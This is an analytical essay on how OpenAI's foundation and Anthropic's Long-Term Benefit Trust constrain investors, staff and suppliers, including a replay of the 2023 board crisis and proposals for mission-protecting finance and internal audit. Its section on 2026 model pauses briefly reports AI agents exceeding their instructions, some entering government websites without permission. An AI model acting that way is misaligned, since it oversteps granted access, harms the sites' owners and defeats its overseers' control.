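The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the company but appoints all of its directors. It keeps its majority of the votes in board elections as long as it holds a single share of a special class, so OpenAI can issue new shares that shrink the foundation's stake without weakening its control of the board. The foundation can also veto changes to the company's stated purpose and certain major transactions.

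Shareholders other than the OpenAI Foundation can remove directors with two-thirds of the votes that the foundation does not hold, but they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes match the October 2025 ownership figures, Microsoft has about 36% of those votes (27 of 74 percentage points), so no removal can succeed without its support. Even with Microsoft, the organizers would need nearly half of the shares that employees and other investors hold. The company's board appears to have seven members, so they could remove two in a twelve-month period. Fried and Reiter doubt that this power matters much, because the foundation can immediately fill an empty seat with anyone it likes.

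OpenAI's charter also requires directors to "solely consider the Mission" on safety and security, and protects them from liability for doing so. Suppose the company expects $2 billion from a new model, but tests suggest that it could help criminals break into hospital computers. Directors of most public benefit corporations could weigh the money against the danger, but OpenAI's directors may not consider the money. On everything else the usual balancing rule applies, and Fried and Reiter point out that the directors could give profit a weight of only 20%.

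The scope of the stricter rule depends on which questions count as safety and security. A subscription price presumably does not, but a release date might. The attorneys general define the term to include every action and decision of the members of the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, so the committee can bring a disputed question under the stricter rule by acting on it.

This committee has the most direct power over products. It reviews how the company develops and releases models, and it can demand safeguards or stop a release, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. The attorneys general required the foundation to keep the committee and to choose a chair who does not sit on the company's board.

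The foundation listed eight directors in December 2025: Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman. Fried and Reiter report that all but one of them also sit on the company's board, so only one person meets the condition for chairing the committee unless the foundation adds a director or takes one off the company's board. The condition applies only to the chair, so other members may be reviewing plans they have already approved as company directors.

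The overlap also gives Altman, the chief executive, a vote in the body that appoints his own board. He has just one of eight votes, but of the four directors who dismissed him in 2023, only D'Angelo remains.

The attorneys general also required that a majority of the company's directors be independent of management and that the foundation act for the mission when it appoints or removes them. The two offices can apparently intervene if the foundation appoints directors who work against the mission or fails to remove them, and in principle they can also intervene if the committee neglects its job. The old board answered to the same officials but had not agreed to anything this specific. The weakness is that an attorney general who doesn't know what the committee was told cannot easily judge whether it should have stopped a release.

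OpenAI may also ask the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement if its structure makes it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation, according to a prediction quoted in Fortune (2026). OpenAI had planned an initial public offering (IPO) for late 2026, but Altman says the company delayed it to address safety concerns, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. Public investors have therefore not yet had to price the foundation's control.

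### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic restrains its investors through the Long-Term Benefit Trust. When it closed its Series C funding round, it created a special class of shares, Class T, and gave them to the trust, which has places for five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The shares let the trust elect and remove some directors, a number that rose in stages as time passed and the company raised money, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. In late 2023 the trust elected one of five directors, and by October 2026 it had the right to elect four of seven.

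The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Like the OpenAI Foundation's directors, they are not elected by outsiders, but a trustee who falls out with the others could lose the seat within a year. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trust.

Anthropic and groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough can enforce the trust agreement, but members of the public cannot. At OpenAI, two public officials oversee the mission, whereas the people who can sue Anthropic's trustees are mostly those the trust is supposed to restrain. They have much more reason to sue trustees for sacrificing too much profit than for sacrificing too little.

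A post on the forum LessWrong by loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, lists who held the board seats shortly before the IPO:

| Elected by | Directors |
|---|---|
| The trust | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis; one vacant seat |
| Common stockholders | Dario Amodei, chief executive; Daniela Amodei, president |
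| Preferred stockholders (mostly investors) | Yasmin Razavi |

The vacancy mattered because it left the trust's directors unable to outvote the other three, as they could when all four of the trust's seats were filled. The board could now split three against three, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would break the tie. The trust could restore its majority by filling the seat.

### What changed when Anthropic went public

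Anthropic filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026 and published its prospectus on October 26. On November 18, it priced about 956 million shares at $83 each, which would raise roughly $79 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The price valued the company at $1.5 trillion and made this the largest IPO on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic Set to Begin Trading as a $1.5 Trillion Company* (2026).

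Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares, which separate votes from money almost completely:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One per share | Yes |
| F | A company that the co-founders own | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
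| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

Anthropic's trust still chooses most of the directors, and the founders, with 50.1% of the vote, now decide who fills the other seats. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of them control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Public investors cannot outvote the founders. Google and Amazon, which supply Anthropic with computing, hold the non-voting Class N shares. At OpenAI, by contrast, Microsoft can block shareholders from removing a director.

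The founders have kept their financial interest along with this control. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 245 million shares for Dario Amodei, including some stock options. At $83 each, they would be worth about $20 billion. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Anthropic's leaders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which would leave him with about $4 billion. He therefore has much less to gain personally from a higher share price than his holding suggests, though still a great deal.

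Under Anthropic's new rules, the Class F share will lapse once most of the founders have left, and the board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* An outsider who won control of the elections would then need more than one annual vote to replace most of the directors. For now, the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having a fully independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee.

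Going public also lets far more investors sue the directors of a public benefit corporation over how they balanced profit and mission. The Delaware Code requires stockholders to hold 2% of the shares to bring such a case, but if the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough. At Anthropic's valuation, 2% would be worth $30 billion. The law still strongly favours the directors.

### Does the failsafe empty the trust of power?

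From the beginning, Anthropic's design let a large enough majority of stockholders override the trust. Anthropic calls this provision a failsafe. Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch" and say it allows stockholders to end the trust and remove the directors it appointed.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that Anthropic had not shown publicly that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Trustees who know that stockholders can abolish the trust have reason to avoid provoking them, so this power could constrain the trustees even if stockholders never use it.

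In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), advisers who helped design the trust defended the provision as a safeguard for stockholders' interests and described the trust as a modest experiment. The required majority grows over time, partly because of "the increasing need for commitment as the company's technology grows more powerful". On this view, investors can correct a bad design early, and the trust becomes harder to undo as the stakes rise.

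How much protection this gives depends on the share of votes needed to amend the trust's provisions. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* says that an earlier charter eventually set that share at 85% of the voting power. An AI model did the site's fact check, so the figure deserves some caution. A related Longterm Wiki entry gives an earlier threshold of 75%, but only for one of two possible routes to amendment. If both figures are right, the share of votes needed to block an amendment fell from just over 25% to just over 15%.

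A threshold as high as 85% leaves the trust with some power, so calling it powerless goes too far. Suppose its directors delay a model by two months and the shares fall by 3%. Some investors would be angry, but others would agree with the delay or not vote, so 85% would be very hard to reach. It would be much easier to reach if the directors dismissed a popular chief executive and the shares fell by 40%. The trust could therefore win moderate disputes but might lose the largest ones, when a mission board is most needed.

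Stockholders could not easily check any of this because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement. By loops's reading, the charter in force in October 2026 gave stockholders no way to override the trust, and it allowed Class T shares to be converted into ordinary ones only if the trust agreed, so the failsafe had to be in the trust agreement.

The prospectus described a different balance of power, in which the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. This answers part of the original criticism, because public investors worried about the next quarter's profits are no longer the main threat. But it gives a formal role to the two groups that did most to defeat OpenAI's board, the senior managers and the staff. They are also much easier to organize than scattered shareholders, since they work together and can talk every day.

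Zvi explains that Anthropic employees receive Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. An engineer who has pledged $5 million of a $6 million holding would have far more say than a colleague with the same holding who has pledged nothing, and would personally lose only $1 million if the shares became worthless. This weakens the objection that greedy staff could overrule the trust, but employees still have an interest in the share price because most donors would like their chosen charities to receive more money. They may also vote against the trust because they think Anthropic's success is good for the world.

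Fried and Reiter mostly approve of a kill switch. They expect it to deter the trust's directors from acting as rashly as they think OpenAI's did, and they predict that any company that installs such guardians in future will copy it. They accept that it also makes the trust more likely to do too little.

### November 2023 under the present rules

The table applies both sets of rules to the main steps of the OpenAI crisis. It assumes that OpenAI's company board and Anthropic's board each have seven members.

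| Step in 2023 | OpenAI's present rules | Anthropic's present rules |
|---|---|---|
| Four of six directors dismissed the chief executive | Four of seven would have to agree; the safety committee could stop a release instead | Four of seven would have to agree, which means all of the trust's directors if the others object |
| Investors pressed for his return but had no vote | They could remove two directors in a year, and the foundation could replace them | Public investors could not outvote the founders |
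| Staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs | No change | No change, but founders and employees could also overrule the trust |
| The directors agreed to resign | They would still have to agree, and the attorneys general could object to their successors | Their agreement might be unnecessary |

OpenAI's directors would now have better choices at the start of a dispute. Several of the board's complaints in 2023 concerned releases and missed safety reviews, and the committee could now halt a release without dismissing anyone. Staff would be less likely to revolt over a postponed product than over the loss of their chief executive. But the committee would have to know about the problem before the release. McCauley learned of the unreviewed release in India after it had happened, and only because an employee told her.

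The directors' legal position would also be stronger, particularly if they chose their public explanation carefully. In 2023 they said that Altman had not been candid. If they instead said that he had misinformed them about safety reviews, they could argue that the dismissal was a safety matter and that the charter forbade them to consider the investors' losses. They could then much more easily answer Kwon's accusation that they were breaching their duties. This would have helped in court, but the 2023 dispute ended before any court could have ruled.

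Suppose four of the seven company directors dismissed Altman, and investors and staff then voted two of those four off the company's board. Both would remain directors of the foundation, which would fill the empty company seats. If all seven kept to their sides and Altman still had his foundation seat, they would split four to three in favor of the dismissal. The foundation's eighth director, who does not sit on the company's board, could then give the directors who backed the dismissal a majority, or leave the foundation tied and unable to choose replacements. Under the new rules, one director could matter as much as Ilya Sutskever did in 2023, when he changed sides and greatly damaged the board's position.

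Nothing in the new structure would stop OpenAI's employees from walking out, which could still force the directors to settle. The attorneys general might then object to the new board. The foundation must appoint directors for the sake of the mission, and text messages in which a dismissed chief executive and a major investor discussed acceptable candidates would look bad. However, changing the 2024 plan took months of discussion, so the new directors might have been running the company for some time before an official objected.

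Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told worried investors and customers in November 2023 that a crisis like OpenAI's could not happen at Anthropic, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. In TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, a spokesperson said that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* confirms from the prospectus that this is still true of the trust itself.

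Anthropic's board can dismiss the chief executive, and the trust elects most of the board. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she could imagine something like the Altman affair happening there. The possibility was remote at the time because the trust elected only one director, but it is more realistic now.

The dismissal would still be hard to carry out. If Dario and Daniela Amodei and the seventh director voted against it, all four of the trust's directors would have to vote for it. If one of those four seats were vacant, they would be one vote short, unless the chief executive was not allowed to break a tie about his own job. The trustees could replace a director who hesitated, but that would take time and warn the founders.

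The same crisis at Anthropic would probably end differently. At OpenAI nobody could remove the directors, so the staff had to pressure them into resigning. Anthropic's employees and founders could instead vote to overrule the trust. Financial Express reports that only continuing founders vote on how to use the Class F share, so the dismissed chief executive might lose his vote, but any four of the other six founders could still decide. The employees could get him back without resigning or having another company offer them jobs.

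Israel was therefore right that Anthropic is less likely to go through five days of stalemate with its survival in doubt. But the same people could defeat the board more easily, which is less reassuring for the mission. A board should dismiss a chief executive only if it thinks its own defeat is unlikely enough, and a lawful way to overrule the directors makes defeat more likely. Anthropic's directors may leave the chief executive in place because they expect to lose a vote, and outsiders would see no sign of conflict.

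### Who stopped the models in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI held back more of its own work than its old board ever did. In September it paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without permission. The following Monday it said it would not release its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as planned.

Management appears to have made these decisions. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributes the delay to concerns from the company's researchers. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, publicly explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Neither NPR nor Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, which draws on CNBC's reporting, mentions the Safety and Security Committee or the foundation.

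The committee may still have influenced the decision. It oversees how OpenAI decides whether a model is safe, and managers may have held the model back because they expected the committee to reject it. But even a formal order would have been a weak test of whether the committee could make Altman obey, since he had already joined other executives in calling for the industry to slow down and had no obvious reason to resist.

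The September decisions show that OpenAI can give up a valuable release when its chief executive agrees. They came at an awkward time, the day before the company's annual developer conference. A mission board has an easier job when management is willing to make such sacrifices, but it cannot assume that management always will be.

Anthropic's trust has used its power to elect directors. As far as is publicly known, it has not removed one, and the directors it elected have not overruled the founders on a safety question. The prospectus warns investors that Anthropic may delay or abandon profitable opportunities for its mission, but Zvi thinks it understates how much the company would give up. As he reads it, Anthropic will not slow its model development unless the rest of the industry does the same. If he is right, trust-appointed directors who wanted Anthropic to slow down alone would have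 to overrule settled company policy.

Zvi also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Its choice of directors partly supports this view. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan, who runs a drug company, and Liddell, who worked in the White House, and neither is known as an AI researcher. They will depend on Anthropic's staff to explain the technical risks, much as OpenAI's directors depended on Altman and Mira Murati. But two of the four OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 were AI researchers, and Sutskever later blamed the rushed process on inexperience in board matters. Narasimhan and Liddell may need more help to recognize a dangerous model, but they have more experience of the kind of dispute that would follow if they tried to stop one.

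## Reducing the leverage of staff, investors and suppliers

The rules at OpenAI and Anthropic determine who chooses the directors, but they leave employees free to quit and suppliers free to hire them. Before a dispute begins, a company could try to weaken those threats by changing how it pays staff, raises money and rents computing power. Some of these changes would make employees less likely to leave, and others would make outside job offers less attractive. The rest would only increase what anyone stands to lose by pressuring the board.

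### More cash and regular share sales

The simplest way to have fewer superstakeholders is to pay people more in cash and less in shares, but this is expensive for a young company. If 500 people at OpenAI had earned the $925,000 that Asplund estimated for technical staff in 2023, replacing their shares with cash would have cost about $308 million a year, nearly a third of the company's first $1 billion of annual revenue.

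Paying employees in cash instead of shares also makes it easier for them to leave, because they have no unvested shares to forfeit. A company could deal with this by deferring some of the cash. A $600,000 bonus due in two years gives an engineer a reason to stay, and it doesn't grow if the company rushes out a risky product.

Salaried employees' preference for stability would help a board that wants to delay a product. But in November 2023 the board caused the instability, so employees who wanted stability had good reason to sign the letter. Paying them only in cash would have removed one motive for the revolt, though they would still have feared losing their jobs.

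More frequent share sales are a cheaper way to reduce employees' leverage. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, OpenAI has moved towards them to appease current and former employees. If an engineer holds $8 million in shares and has never been able to sell any, a board that scares off the buyer puts the full amount at risk. If she has already sold three-quarters of them, only $2 million depends on the next sale.

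A rising valuation can undo this protection. OpenAI's valuation has risen about tenfold since the sale of early 2024, so an engineer who kept $2 million in shares then would now have nearly $20 million at stake, or somewhat less after dilution from new shares. The sales also need outside buyers, who can still withdraw during a crisis. An engineer with $6 million in the bank can also afford to resign on principle, whichever side of the dispute she supports.

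A stock market listing goes further than a tender offer, because no single buyer can cancel the sale. Once Anthropic's employees can sell on the market, they will not have to wait for a tender offer, but they will also see within minutes how a board decision has affected their savings.

### Shares that depend on safety

A company can also keep paying staff in shares but make the number depend on safety. The usual instrument is the performance share unit, a promise to deliver a variable number of shares at the end of a period, typically three years. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests giving employees of AI companies more shares if their company meets its safety goals and avoids accidents, and fewer if it doesn't. Other corporations have linked their chief executives' pay to workforce diversity and carbon emissions, but the chapter gives no example of an AI company that ties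 its staff's shares to safety.

The adjustment has to be large to matter. An engineer might have a target of 1,000 shares at $100 each, and get 1,200 if the company meets its safety goals or 800 if it misses them. If a rushed release misses the goals but lifts the share price to $150, her 800 shares are worth $120,000, the same as 1,200 shares at the old price. If the price rises any further, she does better from the rushed release.

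More generally, if the number of shares can move by a fraction *a* of the target in either direction, the incentive fails once the share price rises by a factor of more than

(1 + *a*) / (1 − *a*).

That factor is 1.5 at *a* = 0.2 and 3 at *a* = 0.5. Startup employees often hope for much more, although a single release would rarely account for all of it.

Boards or their pay committees normally decide whether a company has met its goals. The chapter cites research finding that companies set social and environmental targets so that executives nearly always reach them, and a board that had already drifted could set similarly easy safety targets. The chapter therefore argues that an outside body similar to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would be a better judge. Trustees would then influence every employee's pay, which would give employees a financial reason to want lenient trustees. This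 would be dangerous at Anthropic, where the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

Safety-linked shares could also discourage people from reporting problems. An engineer who loses a fifth of her bonus when the company records an accident has a reason to label an accident as something else. Directors who depend on staff for information would then know less. The company could reduce this risk by rewarding employees who report accidents and by penalizing concealment more heavily than the accident.

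The hardest problem is that some dangers could take decades to appear, whereas bias in a model or a breach of copyright may come to light within months. If an engineer's work creates a danger with a 1% chance of surfacing in any year, the chance that it surfaces during a three-year vesting period is only about 3%, so she will almost certainly collect her full bonus. Over thirty years the chance is about 26%, but few recruits would accept a job that held back their shares for that long.

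### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI's exit agreements, which kept Jacob Hilton quiet for a time, show what can happen when a company has discretion over shares that employees have already earned. Willison (2024) quotes a May 17, 2024 Vox report that the agreements banned criticism of OpenAI for life, and that even acknowledging that the agreement existed would violate it. Employees who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity. AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024) adds that employees had to decide fairly quickly.

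Business Insider reports that startup employees accept lower salaries to earn their vested shares, and that a California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back those shares was "egregious and unusual".

Altman apologized and wrote that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents, including one dated April 10, 2023, that showed he had signed the incorporation papers for the holding company that handled employees' equity. According to Vox, several passages in those papers gave the company near-arbitrary power. Gizmodo read the documents as suggesting that Altman did know. He approved the terms by signing the papers, but he may not have read them closely.

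On May 23, OpenAI assured former employees in writing that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. NBC Los Angeles reports that it also promised not to enforce any non-solicitation terms, or the ban on criticism except where both sides had agreed to it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) describes the people released as a majority of past employees. The promise about units covered only cancellation, and a company can put pressure on shareholders in other ways. For example, managers of a private company who decide who may take part in a tender offer can exclude a critic, leaving her with shares she cannot sell.

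The threat of losing vested shares would make employees hesitate to leave, so a mission board might want the power to take those shares back. But this power would have been of little use at OpenAI in November 2023, when investors were already talking of valuing the shares at zero. In quieter times, managers usually handle departures, and they can use the same threat to keep safety researchers from speaking out. A company that attaches such conditions to shares should at least exempt anything an employee tells the directors or a regulator.

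### Capping investors' profits

A cap on profits, like the one OpenAI had until October 2025, can make bold plans less attractive to the people who would profit from them. For example, investors might choose between a cautious plan that is certain to return 15 times their money and a bold one with a 20% chance of returning 100 times and an 80% chance of returning nothing. The bold plan returns 20 times their money on average, so they would prefer it. A cap of 20 times would reduce that average to 4 times, and they would prefer the cautious plan.

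A cap also makes it harder to raise money. In the same example, a rival without a cap can offer investors the full 20, so they will put their money there. OpenAI justified its move away from the cap by arguing that donations and capped investments could not cover the enormous cost of developing AGI.

OpenAI set its cap on investors' returns too high to reduce their leverage much. Investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calculates that this would have let Microsoft earn $1.3 trillion on $13 billion. At the later valuation of $852 billion, Microsoft's 27% would be worth about $230 billion, less than a fifth of that limit.

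### Debt with a mission attached

Two proposals would make it cheaper for companies to raise money if they keep their social commitments. *Corporate Finance for Social Good* (Lund, 2021) proposes a "corporate social responsibility bond", which the company need not repay if it does what the lenders want. Lund's example is a coal-fired power company that would spend $150 million on equipment to clean its smoke and get back only $70 million in benefits. Its managers won't accept a loss of $80 million, so people who care about clean air lend it that amount. The company keeps the money if it installs the equipment and otherwise must repay it with penalty interest.

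For an AI company the sums could be far larger. If one safety delay would cost $2 billion in lost business, lenders would need to put up about that much, or about 0.7% of the roughly $300 billion that Lund estimates Americans give to all causes each year. Lenders can also inspect a chimney more easily than they can judge whether a laboratory used a delay for serious testing. If backers pay a company to be careful, its managers have a reason to threaten recklessness the next time they need money.

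Dana Brakman Reiser and Steven Dean describe the other proposal, FLY ("flexible low-yield") paper, in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Creative Financing for Social Enterprise*. FLY paper is long-term debt that pays below-market interest and that lenders can convert into shares on favourable terms if the founders sell out. Brakman Reiser and Dean think founders and socially minded investors would cooperate if each could trust the other not to cash out. Lenders show their commitment by accepting low interest, and founders by agreeing to share the proceeds of a sale.

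Conversion hurts existing shareholders by diluting them. A founder who owns 90,000 of a company's 9 million shares has 1% of the company. If the lenders convert their debt into 1 million new shares, the total rises to 10 million, the new shares make up 10% of it, and the founder's stake falls to 0.9%. If the shares are worth $80 billion in total before and after, the value of her stake falls from $800 million to $720 million. The real loss would be a little smaller, because conversion also cancels the debt.

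That is a weak deterrent, because she would still gain from abandoning the mission if doing so raised the company's value by more than about 11% (0.9 × 1.11 ≈ 1). The prospect of losing a tenth would hardly stop employees who expect, as many at OpenAI did, to lose everything unless the board gives way.

The conversion might not happen. Brakman Reiser and Dean tie it mainly to a sale of the founders' shares, although *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes FLY paper as converting when founders abandon the mission. They accept that it does not catch gradual drift and suggest adding other triggers, such as excessive pay for the founders. OpenAI was not sold in November 2023, so the basic version would not have converted. A company could add the forced departure of most of its mission board as a trigger, but lawyers would then argue over whether the directors had left voluntarily.

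Either kind of debt could also raise cash to pay staff and suppliers, so the company would need to give them fewer shares. But someone would have to buy the debt. Lund expects most of the money for her bonds to come from foundations, wealthy families' investment offices and endowments. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Sustainable Finance* (2024) puts the market for debt that finances environmental and social projects at a trillion dollars, but most buyers in that market still expect a financial return, whereas Lund's lenders would lose their money if all went well.

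FLY paper requires a smaller sacrifice, but at the scale of an AI company it is still large. A buyer who lends $10 billion at 2% when other borrowers would pay 7% gives up $500 million a year. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that a private startup can't spread that burden by selling to the general public. The shares that Anthropic's founders and employees have pledged to charity might one day supply some of the money, but those donors would have a conflict of interest in judging another AI company because their wealth depends on Anthropic.

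Impact Entrepreneur's *Why Impact Finance Innovation Struggles to Scale* explains that FLY paper has remained largely theoretical because it is complicated, lawyers have no standard template for it, and investors aren't asking for it. Negotiating the terms can also cost too much for a small deal. An AI company raising billions could easily pay the lawyers, so its bigger obstacle is the shortage of willing lenders. Brakman Reiser and Dean name some social enterprises that were early users of convertible debt, including the technology company Ai-Media, but these used more ordinary versions.

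### Using several computing suppliers

Using several computing suppliers is already common, unlike convertible mission debt. Having several suppliers weakens any one supplier's threat to cut the company off, but not the staff's threat to leave.

OpenAI now has several suppliers, but its planned spending is still concentrated. By the end of 2025, its announced or reported commitments included about $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft, $38 billion with Amazon and $22 billion with CoreWeave, a specialist in renting out AI chips. Oracle and Microsoft accounted for about nine-tenths of that total. Anthropic relied mainly on Amazon and Google and had agreed to buy $30 billion of capacity from Microsoft. Because these are spending plans, they are only a rough guide to which computers each company uses today, and later deals will have changed the proportions.

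Switching suppliers takes work because Amazon's and Google's chips need different software from Nvidia's. A company that has signed contracts to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing also needs revenue to pay for them, which makes a long delay to a profitable model harder to afford.

### Restricting the supplier's right to hire

A licence could instead lapse if the supplier hired away the staff. If hiring more than a tenth of OpenAI's research staff within ninety days had ended Microsoft's licence in 2023, Microsoft would have had to choose between hiring the staff and keeping its rights to the technology. The employees could still have resigned, but they would have been much slower to continue the same work elsewhere. Directors who feared a transfer to Microsoft more than a stoppage would have had more reason to hold out.

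Such a clause would be hard to obtain, because Microsoft invested partly to get secure rights. Its present licence runs until 2032, so OpenAI would have to persuade it to give something up. The clause could also harm OpenAI, which would lose customers if Microsoft had to stop selling its models. Enforcement would be slow, since a court might take months to decide whether Microsoft had crossed the limit, and incomplete, since Microsoft's engineers would still know what they had learned.

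A more direct measure would be an agreement that bars a supplier from recruiting the company's staff as a group. Under such an agreement, Microsoft could not lawfully have promised "positions for all OpenAI employees" (staff letter, quoted in Fan and Nguyen).

California law limits how far OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco, can reduce staff leverage through employment contracts. The state's Business and Professions Code voids almost every contract that stops an employee from joining a competitor. Promises by employees not to recruit their colleagues may also be unenforceable. A California appeal court struck one down in 2018 in a dispute between two healthcare staffing companies, AMN and Aya. OpenAI may therefore have given up little when it promised in May 2024 not to enforce its own non-solicitation terms.

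Agreements between employers not to recruit one another's staff raise a separate problem under federal antitrust law. In 2010 the Justice Department sued Apple, Google and four other technology companies for promising not to approach one another's employees. The companies settled. In 2015 a court approved a $415 million settlement between four of them and workers who had sued over such agreements. AI companies that agreed not to hire one another's staff during boardroom disputes would risk similar lawsuits, whatever their motives.

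Antitrust law is more lenient when a restriction is a reasonably necessary part of a genuine collaboration. In 2021 a federal appeal court accepted a ban on poaching between AMN and Aya because their collaboration reasonably required it. A clause between OpenAI and a computing partner might pass the same test if it covered only mass recruitment and ended with the partnership. California law could still be an obstacle, since in 2007 a state appeal court refused to enforce a no-hire clause between a consulting firm and its client, partly because it covered employees who had never worked for that client. A licence that lapses does not forbid hiring outright, but a judge might decide that losing the licence has the same effect.

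Even a valid no-hire clause would bind only the company that signed it. OpenAI's staff could still have gone to Google or a startup, though the clause would have made it harder for them to move together. The clause would also limit the choices of employees who want to leave because their employer is reckless, unless it made an exception for them.

### Effects and adoption

| Measure | Effect on a dispute with the board | Use so far |
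|---|---|---|
| More cash, fewer shares | Weakens the financial motive to leave; deferred cash also makes leaving costly | Cash bonuses are ordinary; using them to protect a mission board is a proposal |
| Regular share sales | Make staff less likely to leave over one cancelled sale | OpenAI has moved towards them |
| Safety-linked shares | Raise the price of pressing for an unsafe release | Executives elsewhere have pay linked to social goals; a proposal for AI staff |
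| Profit cap | Lowers the reward for pressing the board, but only if the cap is low | OpenAI, 2019 to 2025 |
| Bonds forgiven if goals are met | Only raise the price of pressing the board | Lund's version is a proposal |
| Debt that converts to shares | Only raises the price of pressing the board | FLY paper is largely theoretical; ordinary convertible debt is common |
| Several computing suppliers | Weaken one supplier's threat; may improve the staff's outside option | OpenAI and Anthropic |
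| Licence that lapses after mass hiring | Worsens the staff's outside option | A proposal |
| Ban on collective recruitment | Worsens the staff's outside option | Exists in some business partnerships; legally risky in California |

Most of these measures need the consent of the people whose leverage they would reduce. Managers negotiate the company's contracts, investors can refuse to fund it, and a supplier will not weaken its own licence without getting something in return. A board has its best chance when the other side wants something only the board can grant. In 2025, when investors wanted an end to OpenAI's profit cap, its directors could have asked for limits on mass hiring in return.

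## Preparing a board to act, and giving it outside support

A board can hire a lawyer, keep its own records and line up a successor without anyone else's agreement, which it would need to limit mass hiring or change how staff are paid. OpenAI's directors had the legal power they needed in November 2023, but they had done little of this preparation before they voted to dismiss Sam Altman, and they had no time for it afterwards. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, describes a meeting at which Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the dismissal or resign, and said the executive team would quit otherwise.

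### Information that does not come from the chief executive

Delaware law lets directors examine a company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to their position. That right is of limited use to part-time directors, because they have to know which records to ask for. Schuett (2023) also points out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that executives may tell a board what they think it wants to hear.

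His remedy is an internal audit team, which checks whether the company's risk management works and reports to the board instead of senior management. The head of internal audit tells the directors how far they can trust the chief risk officer's report of how large a risk is.

One of the old board's complaints shows what such a team might catch. According to the summary of Hagey's reporting, Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. An auditor with access to the committee's records would probably have found the discrepancy quickly. The board could then have published it in one sentence, without exposing any employee as the source.

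It is unclear whether one such fact would have persuaded 770 people. Schuett himself says it is hard to tell what, if anything, internal audit would have changed at OpenAI. Auditors are good at checking whether a review took place, but several complaints about Altman concerned what he had said to people in private.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of models, of the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring) and of a company's governance. Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce specialists and go out of date quickly as people find new ways round a model's safeguards. Governance audits, which cover matters such as who can approve a release and who can override a safety decision, cost the least, disturb engineers least and stay accurate longest. They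 would give a board that doubts its chief executive most of the information it needs.

Managers can capture internal audit too. Schuett notes that senior executives often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper, and that few people understand both auditing and AI. He found no public sign that any leading developer had an internal audit team. A board that sets one up should appoint its head and set that person's pay. It should also pay the auditors in cash, since auditors who held shares could lose money if their findings delayed a release.

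Closer supervision can also make a chief executive less forthcoming. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) models companies in general, where a chief executive shares information partly to get the board's advice, but doing so gives the directors more to judge him by. Suppose he values their advice at 10 and his job at 100, and sharing some bad news raises his chance of dismissal by 6 percentage points. He gains 10 by sharing it and loses 6 on average, so he tells the board. If an AI system can supply most of the same advice, the board's advice may be worth only 4 to him, and he keeps the news to himself.

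In Ferreira and Li's model, companies make their boards less independent so that chief executives have less to fear from being open with them. The boards then supervise less closely and dismiss fewer people. A mission board that did this would defeat its own purpose, so it has more reason to seek sources of information that don't depend on the chief executive's goodwill.

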